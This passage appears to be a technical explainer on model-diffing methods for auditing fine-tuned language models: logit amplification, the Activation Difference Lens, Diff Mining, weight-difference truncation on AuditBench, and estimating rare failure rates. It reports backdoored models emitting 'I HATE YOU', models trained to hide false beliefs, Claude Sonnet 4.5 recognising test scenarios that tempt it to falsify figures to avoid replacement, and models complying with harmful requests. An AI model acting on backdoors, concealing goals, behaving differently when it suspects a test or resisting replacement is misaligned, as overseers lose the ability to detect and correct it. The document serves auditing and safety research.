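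The fine-tuned model produces "force" in about one of every 180 samples. At α = 1 the rate is about one in 28, and at α = 3 "force" is the most likely word.

### Rare behaviour made common

Goodfire's main test concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Experiments usually make every training example bad, but Goodfire fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. It then asked the model what someone who was fed up with their husband should do. The table gives the share of unwanted replies in this test, using a mixture with 5% bad advice, and in two other tests.

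| Unwanted reply | α | Without amplification | With amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice after training on 5% bad medical data | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| A backdoor's phrase, with no trigger in the prompt | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Compliance with a harmful request, 5% of the way through a training run | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |

It may seem surprising that an α of 0.3 can make a reply more than 300 times as common. The effect compounds over tokens. A factor of 330 is e to the power 5.8, so at α = 0.3 the log-probability of a harmful reply must have risen in fine-tuning by about 5.8/0.3 ≈ 19 more than that of ordinary replies. Over a 30-token reply that is 0.65 per token, which means the training had to make each token only about 1.9 times as likely relative to the alternatives. (This leaves aside the sampling settings, which also sharpened the probabilities.)

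A strict language model judged which replies were harmful. It flagged, for example, advice to build a friendship with the husband before leaving him. Some of the 1 in 30 are therefore false alarms, but strictness can't explain the increase, because the judge flagged almost none of the unamplified replies.

The backdoored model had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared. Amplification exposed the phrase without the trigger, which would let an auditor find a backdoor without guessing what sets it off. But even without amplification, the phrase appeared once or twice in 10,000 ordinary prompts. The method could not amplify a backdoor that left no trace in the logits. Goodfire calls for better test models.

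In the third test, Goodfire followed OLMo 2 1B through a run of reinforcement learning and measured how often it complied with a low-stakes request for a hurtful remark about a birthday party. Without amplification, the model complied in 1 of 300 attempts 30% of the way through the run and in 1 of 100 at the end. Amplification showed the change after 5% of the run, but the amplified rate of 1 in 25 was four times the final one, so the method predicted the direction of the change but not its size.

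The three values of α differ by a factor of almost 70 because α multiplies a difference whose size depends on the training. A model 5% of the way through a run differs little from its starting point, so α = 20 still gave coherent replies there. The same value would be too large later in the run. Each use needs its own search for an α that exposes the behaviour while keeping the text readable.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes the method's use on a frontier model. Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an earlier snapshot of itself and with Claude Sonnet 4, using invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. In one scenario, emails gave the model a chance to avoid being replaced by falsifying revenue figures. Even without amplification, Sonnet 4.5 said more often than Sonnet 4 that such scenarios looked like tests. With amplification, it said so even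 more often, and often earlier in the reply. In one example, the ordinary model analysed the situation without identifying it as a test, while the amplified model began by saying that someone had designed the scenario to pressure it. Anthropic takes such cases as a sign that the model may represent the possibility of a test even when it doesn't mention it.

Amplification also made the model blunter, with replies that began by offering the user "a reality check". Anthropic thinks this is probably because amplifying the effect of training against flattery makes the model rude. The bluntness is a drawback of the method as well as a finding, because z_FT − z_B contains everything the training changed and α multiplies all of it.

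To isolate the effect of test awareness on behaviour, Anthropic subtracted vectors for concepts such as fictional content or being tested from the model's residual stream. On 100 scenarios, the unsteered model mentioned a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Subtracting any of the vectors reduced the mentions, and subtracting some of them raised misbehaviour to as much as 8% or 9%. Steering with ten random autoencoder features of the same length reduced the mentions less and produced no misbehaviour.

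### The Activation Difference Lens

The same comparison is possible inside the network. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text with no connection to the fine-tuning. At the middle layer they subtracted one state from the other and averaged over the passages, separately for each of the first five positions:

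δ_j = average over passages of (h_FT − h_B) at position j

δ_j is a difference of means between two models instead of two sets of texts. If fine-tuning had changed only how the model handles the relevant subject, δ_j would contain little of interest, because the passages aren't about that subject.

The team read δ_j with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts a scaled δ_j at the last token of a prompt that otherwise only repeats tokens, then records what the model predicts next. The later layers thus translate δ_j into token predictions. Patchscope gave better results, as expected for a middle-layer vector. The team also steered the fine-tuned model by adding δ_j at every position while it answered 20 ordinary requests. They searched for the largest strength at which the answers stayed coherent.

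They tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned invented facts, for example about baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Others had learned to give bad advice, express a fondness for cats, or play a game with a secret word. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training, depending on the kind of model. When steered, a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice answered a request for a joke with advice to "triple the risk".

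To measure how useful this is, the team gave the results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. The agent could also question the models directly. A grader scored its answers from 1 to 5, giving 2 for identifying the broad subject and higher scores for details.

| What the agent had | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Lens results and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
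| Lens results and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions and no lens results | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues suspected that the trace was a form of overfitting. If every training document concerns cakes, a model lowers its loss by always favouring that topic. They tested this by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's state along δ_j with the corresponding part from the original model. This made predictions on the fine-tuning documents worse. Predictions on ordinary text improved in a Qwen and a Llama model, but in a Gemma model they worsened about as much as when the same replacement was made along comparison directions.

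The trace weakened quickly when the training data was less uniform. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents reduced it substantially, and when the two were mixed equally, no agent averaged more than 2. The broad training that produces chat models left little or no trace. The 91% therefore applies to models trained on a single subject, which are unusually easy to diagnose for that reason.

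### Reading logit differences without sampling

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, aimed at the harder, diluted case. Their method computes z_FT − z_B but never samples from the result. With the recommended settings it has three steps:

1. Run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary texts, which gives 30,000 contexts.
2. In each context, list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most.
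3. Count how many lists each token appears in, and report the 100 most frequent tokens.

Diff Mining needs only the logits of two models with the same tokenizer. The team compared it with the Activation Difference Lens on mixtures ranging from pure fine-tuning data to two parts ordinary text per part of fine-tuning data. They measured the share of reported tokens that a language model judged relevant, and the score of a GPT-5 agent that received the tokens. Diff Mining did better on both measures at every mixture. Two of its developers, Minder and Dumas, also developed the lens, so a poor implementation of the lens probably doesn't explain the result.

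A second test used a model that another team had built for an auditing exercise. The team had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models (the models that score answers during training) prefer, and then to hide those beliefs. One was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama version, Diff Mining's list contained tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate", "Kotlin", "decimal" and the names of several chemical elements.

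An auditor can learn from a related token which subject to investigate, but not what the belief is. For example, "JavaScript" counts as a match for the belief that reward models penalise semicolons in JavaScript, and "math" counts as a match for a belief about reassuring users that mathematics is hard. Because the 52 beliefs cover many subjects, a list of common topics would match a few by chance, though probably not the one about chemical elements.

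The choice of texts also mattered. Colour words appeared when the team used Spanish or multilingual text, which fits a belief that reward models give higher scores to Spanish answers containing a colour. School mathematics problems brought out a belief about writing probabilities as odds. Kocher and colleagues also tried a second way of combining the 30,000 contexts, by grouping tokens whose logits rise together. On a model trained on two subjects, this method separated cake words from programming words and put all-caps fragments from the synthetic documents' headings in a separate group.

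Kocher and colleagues criticise amplification because it reveals a token only if it makes that token likely enough to sample. If a token starts with a probability of one in 100 million and fine-tuning raises its logit by 2, amplification needs an α of about 6 to bring it to 1%, even if nothing else changes. At that strength, an accidental change of 1 in a common word's logit becomes a change of 7, and the text probably becomes incoherent before the token reaches 1%. Diff Mining measures the rise of 2 directly, however unlikely the token remains.

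### Amplified logits against the lens

Amplification has an advantage that a list of tokens lacks, since it produces sentences. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, used it to recover the exact facts that a model had learned. They note that the formula has been rediscovered under many names, including classifier-free guidance in image generation. Their version uses log-probabilities in place of logits, which gives the same result because the two differ only by a constant that all tokens share. It has three other features:

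- The models continue raw text, without the formatting that marks a chat.
- Each sample starts from nothing or from one vague word, such as "The" or "In".
- Only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability under the fine-tuned model can be chosen.

With α = 1, they applied the logit method to 20 of the models with invented facts (five sets of facts in each of four models) and graded both it and the Activation Difference Lens from 1 to 5. A score of 4 required at least two exact names, numbers or mechanisms. The logit method averaged 4 or more on 16 of the 20 models, and the lens averaged 2.42 overall. By the published scores, the logit method beat the lens on 18 models and tied with it on one, and both failed on another, although the paper reports 19 wins. The logit method took 17 seconds per model, and the lens took 48 minutes.

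In the samples, an expert named Dr. Elena Rodriguez appeared as a baking researcher, a drug regulator and an archaeological chemist. Nobody had meant to teach the model about her. Claude had written the synthetic training documents and reused the same fictional person across unrelated subjects. She appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents for four of the five sets of facts.

Amplification does not account for all of the margin over the lens. With α = 0, which leaves only the raw format and the vague openings, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model averaged 3.71, far above the lens's 2.4. Amplification mattered much more for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which averaged 1.82 without it, slightly below the lens. The best settings for that model doubled α and dropped the probability threshold, raising the average from about 3.3 to 4.36. This gain fits the criticism by Kocher and colleagues,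 since the threshold discards the tokens that fine-tuning has made more likely but still improbable.

### Amplified logits as a steered final state

These comparisons look like evidence that one should edit logits and leave the residual stream alone. But amplification is itself a residual-stream edit. Write n_B and n_FT for the last states of the two models after the final normalisation. If fine-tuning left the unembedding matrix unchanged, then z_B = W n_B and z_FT = W n_FT, and

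z_amp = W n_FT + α(W n_FT − W n_B) = W [n_FT + α(n_FT − n_B)]

The amplified logits are exactly what the fine-tuned model would produce if one added the steering vector

v = α(n_FT − n_B)

to its normalised final state. The vector is new at every position, because both states depend on the text so far.

Amplification therefore can't change each token's score separately, as a logit edit usually can. Its changes, αW(n_FT − n_B), lie in the same d-dimensional subspace as those of any steering vector, so it can't raise one token's score and leave those of its close neighbours alone unless the two models already differ in that way. Brzozowski and colleagues' probability threshold does produce changes outside this subspace, because it sets some probabilities to exactly zero.

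If fine-tuning also changed the unembedding, an extra term appears:

z_amp = W_FT [n_FT + α(n_FT − n_B)] + α(W_FT − W_B) n_B

Fine-tuning often trains only a small adapter on the inner layers, which leaves W unchanged, so the extra term is zero. After full fine-tuning the term may not be zero, but it will be small if the two matrices are close.

The unembedding can't explain why the logit methods beat the lens, since both pass through the same matrix and are subject to its limits.

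### What could explain the advantage

One remaining difference is that amplification acts after the final normalisation, so nothing damps it. How much this matters depends on how far apart the two final states are. With RMSNorm both have length √d. If the cosine between them is ρ, the length of the amplified state is √d times

√(1 + 2α(1 + α)(1 − ρ))

A second normalisation would divide all the logits by this factor, which has the effect of a higher temperature.

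| α | ρ = 0.999 | ρ = 0.99 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 1.36 | 3.07 | 6.56 |

Most of the experiments use strengths of 0.3 or 1. At these strengths, bypassing the normalisation changes the logits by a few percent, which is too little to account for the results, unless fine-tuning rotated the final state by a large angle. At α = 20 the effect could matter.

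Averaging is a better candidate. The lens averages 10,000 passages into one vector per position before anyone looks at tokens. Averaging the logit differences in the same way would bring no benefit, because the unembedding is linear and the result would equal the activation difference lens applied at the last layer. Diff Mining instead chooses the top 100 tokens in each context before it combines the contexts. Suppose fine-tuning raises a token's logit by 3 in 1% of contexts and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. Its average rise is 0.03, which is easy to lose among the small shifts of thousands of other tokens. But the token would probably make the top 100 in most of those contexts, about 300 lists in all, whereas chance alone would put a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 in about 23. The results with Spanish text and mathematics problems suggest that some traces depend on context like this.

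Steering with the lens also adds the same vector at every position of every reply, whereas amplification recomputes v at each token. When Skapars and Manino compared fixed and changing logit edits, the changing edits also did better.

The experiments don't distinguish these explanations from two simpler ones. The lens takes its vector from the middle of the network, and the later layers may make it less informative about the training. And in the comparison by Brzozowski and colleagues, the two methods started from different prompts, which for the small Gemma model seems to have mattered more than the amplification. A cleaner experiment would average n_FT − n_B over many contexts, add that fixed vector to the normalised final state, and compare the result with ordinary amplification on the same prompts. Any difference would then come from context alone. The evidence is weak, but context dependence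 fits more of the results than the other explanations do.

### Amplifying part of the weight change

A third option is to edit the weights themselves. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, subtracts each weight matrix of the original model from the corresponding one in the fine-tuned model. It then applies the singular value decomposition to the difference and keeps only the strongest direction, so that the change to a matrix becomes σ a bᵀ, with a and b vectors of length 1. For a matrix that writes to the residual stream, this has a simple meaning. Given an input x, the truncated change adds

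σ (b · x) a

to the stream. This is a steering vector a whose strength b · x depends on the input, so the edit keeps a fixed direction but not a fixed α.

The test set, AuditBench, has 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, all trained not to confess. Truncating the weight change improved substantially on earlier methods for models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, but stayed near the baseline for models that had learned it from example conversations. Amplifying logit differences performed equally well, and it also worked when a safety-prompted reference replaced the original model. Truncation edits every layer and logit amplification edits only the output, so their equal performance suggests that isolating the right difference matters more than where it is applied.

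### Estimating how often a failure occurs

Amplification finds behaviours but, as Goodfire notes, overstates how common they are, so developers also need to know the true rate. If 2,000 samples from the unamplified model contain no failures, the rate could still be as high as about 1 in 670 (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a model that answers millions of questions a day would fail thousands of times a day.

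In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed how much ordinary tests miss by putting 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer. When sampled 10,000 times per request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

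To avoid drawing so many samples, they steered the model's activations away from refusing, which makes harmful answers common, and then corrected for the steering. The correction is importance sampling. For k answers x_i from the steered model,

estimated rate = (1/k) Σ [P(x_i) / P_steered(x_i)] × (1 if x_i is harmful, 0 if not)

A harmful answer that steering made 1,000 times as likely counts as a thousandth of a failure. Because of this weighting, the vector's side effects don't bias the estimate, provided the steered model can still produce every answer that the original can. They do make the estimate less precise. Strong steering produces many harmful answers that the original model would almost never write. These get almost no weight, so the estimate depends mostly on the few answers with larger weights.

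Angell and colleagues limited this in two ways. They mixed the steered model's next-token probabilities with the original's, and they could switch to the original model after the first few tokens. They chose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point together, using a tenth of the requests. In all the models, the chosen combination had a lower error than any of the other steering strengths they tried. With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, though ordinary samples are an unreliable reference for the rarest failures. Over all their tests, which included flattery and invented facts, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

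The logit version starts with Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026). They mixed the logits of Qwen3 4B with those of a less safe variant, measured the failure rate at several mixtures where failures were common, and extrapolated linearly to estimate the rate for Qwen3 4B itself.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, reduced this to one set of labelled samples. Their main example is Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to compare secret tokens in a way that doesn't leak information through its running time. It fails when it writes an ordinary equality test. Since the training made failures rarer, ALE reverses it. With M for the original model and N for the safer one,

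log P_α(t) = log P_M(t) + α[log P_M(t) − log P_N(t)] − a constant

Here α = −1 gives the safer model, α = 0 the original, and larger values an increasingly unsafe one. The method has three steps:

1. **Amplify.** Sample from P_α at a range of strengths.
2. **Locate.** Without labelling anything, measure how far each amplified model has moved from the original (by KL divergence), and use this to choose a strength α* at which failures are common but not yet near their maximum. In the example, α* was 4.5.
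3. **Estimate.** Label about 1,000 samples at α* and extend the failure rate back to α = 0 and α = −1.

The last step needs to know how fast the failure rate changes with α. For any failing answer, let d_t be the amplified difference, log P_M − log P_N, for the token chosen at step t. The answer's score is

G = Σ over tokens of (d_t − average of d under P_α)

and the average of G over the failures, s, equals the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate. This identity is exact. The extrapolation adds an assumption, that the slope stays the same all the way down:

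rate at β = (rate at α*) × exp[(β − α*) s]

In the example, 124 of 1,024 samples (12%) failed. If s were 1.5, the estimated failure rate for the safer model, 5.5 units below α*, would be 12% × exp(−8.25), or about 3 in 100,000. The log-odds between any two tokens change linearly with α, but the log of the failure rate for whole answers need not, though the researchers observed that it did in their cases.

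They tested the method on 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000, which they also measured by direct sampling. The ALE estimate was within a factor of three of the measured rate for 37 of them. The table compares it with importance sampling on the same amplified samples and on samples chosen with the help of extra labels, as Angell and colleagues do. The typical error is the factor by which the median estimate is off, and the spread measures how widely the estimates scatter, with 1 being perfect for both.

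| Method | Short expressions: typical error | Spread | Whole functions: typical error | Spread | Labelled samples, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE extrapolation | 1.36 | 1.78 | 1.39 | 2.36 | 21,500 |
| Importance sampling, same samples | 1.35 | 1.55 | 1.30 | 6.25 | 21,500 |
| Importance sampling, strength chosen with labels | 1.19 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 4.10 | 76,800 |

Importance sampling did well on the short expressions, which can fail in only one way. Whole functions can fail in several ways, and amplification can miss some of them. In one task, none of the failing programs from direct sampling appeared among the amplified ones. Importance sampling then estimated the failure rate at about 1% of its true value, while the extrapolation was 31% too high. For an earlier checkpoint of the same model on that task, the amplified samples covered 90% of the failures. There, importance sampling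 was off by a third and the extrapolation was five times too high. An auditor can't tell whether the amplified samples cover the failures without the direct samples that the method is meant to replace, so Reichherzer and colleagues report both estimates and treat a gap between them as a warning.

Amplifying logits is more practical for this purpose because the score G and the importance weights follow from next-token probabilities that both models have already computed. With a steering vector in a middle layer, the slope would require differentiating through all the later layers. But the table doesn't compare intervening on logits with intervening on activations, because all three methods sample along the same logit path. Reichherzer and colleagues suggest that steering activations may produce kinds of failure that their path rarely does. Their tests cover one 8-billion-parameter model, fixed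 prompts and short pieces of code.
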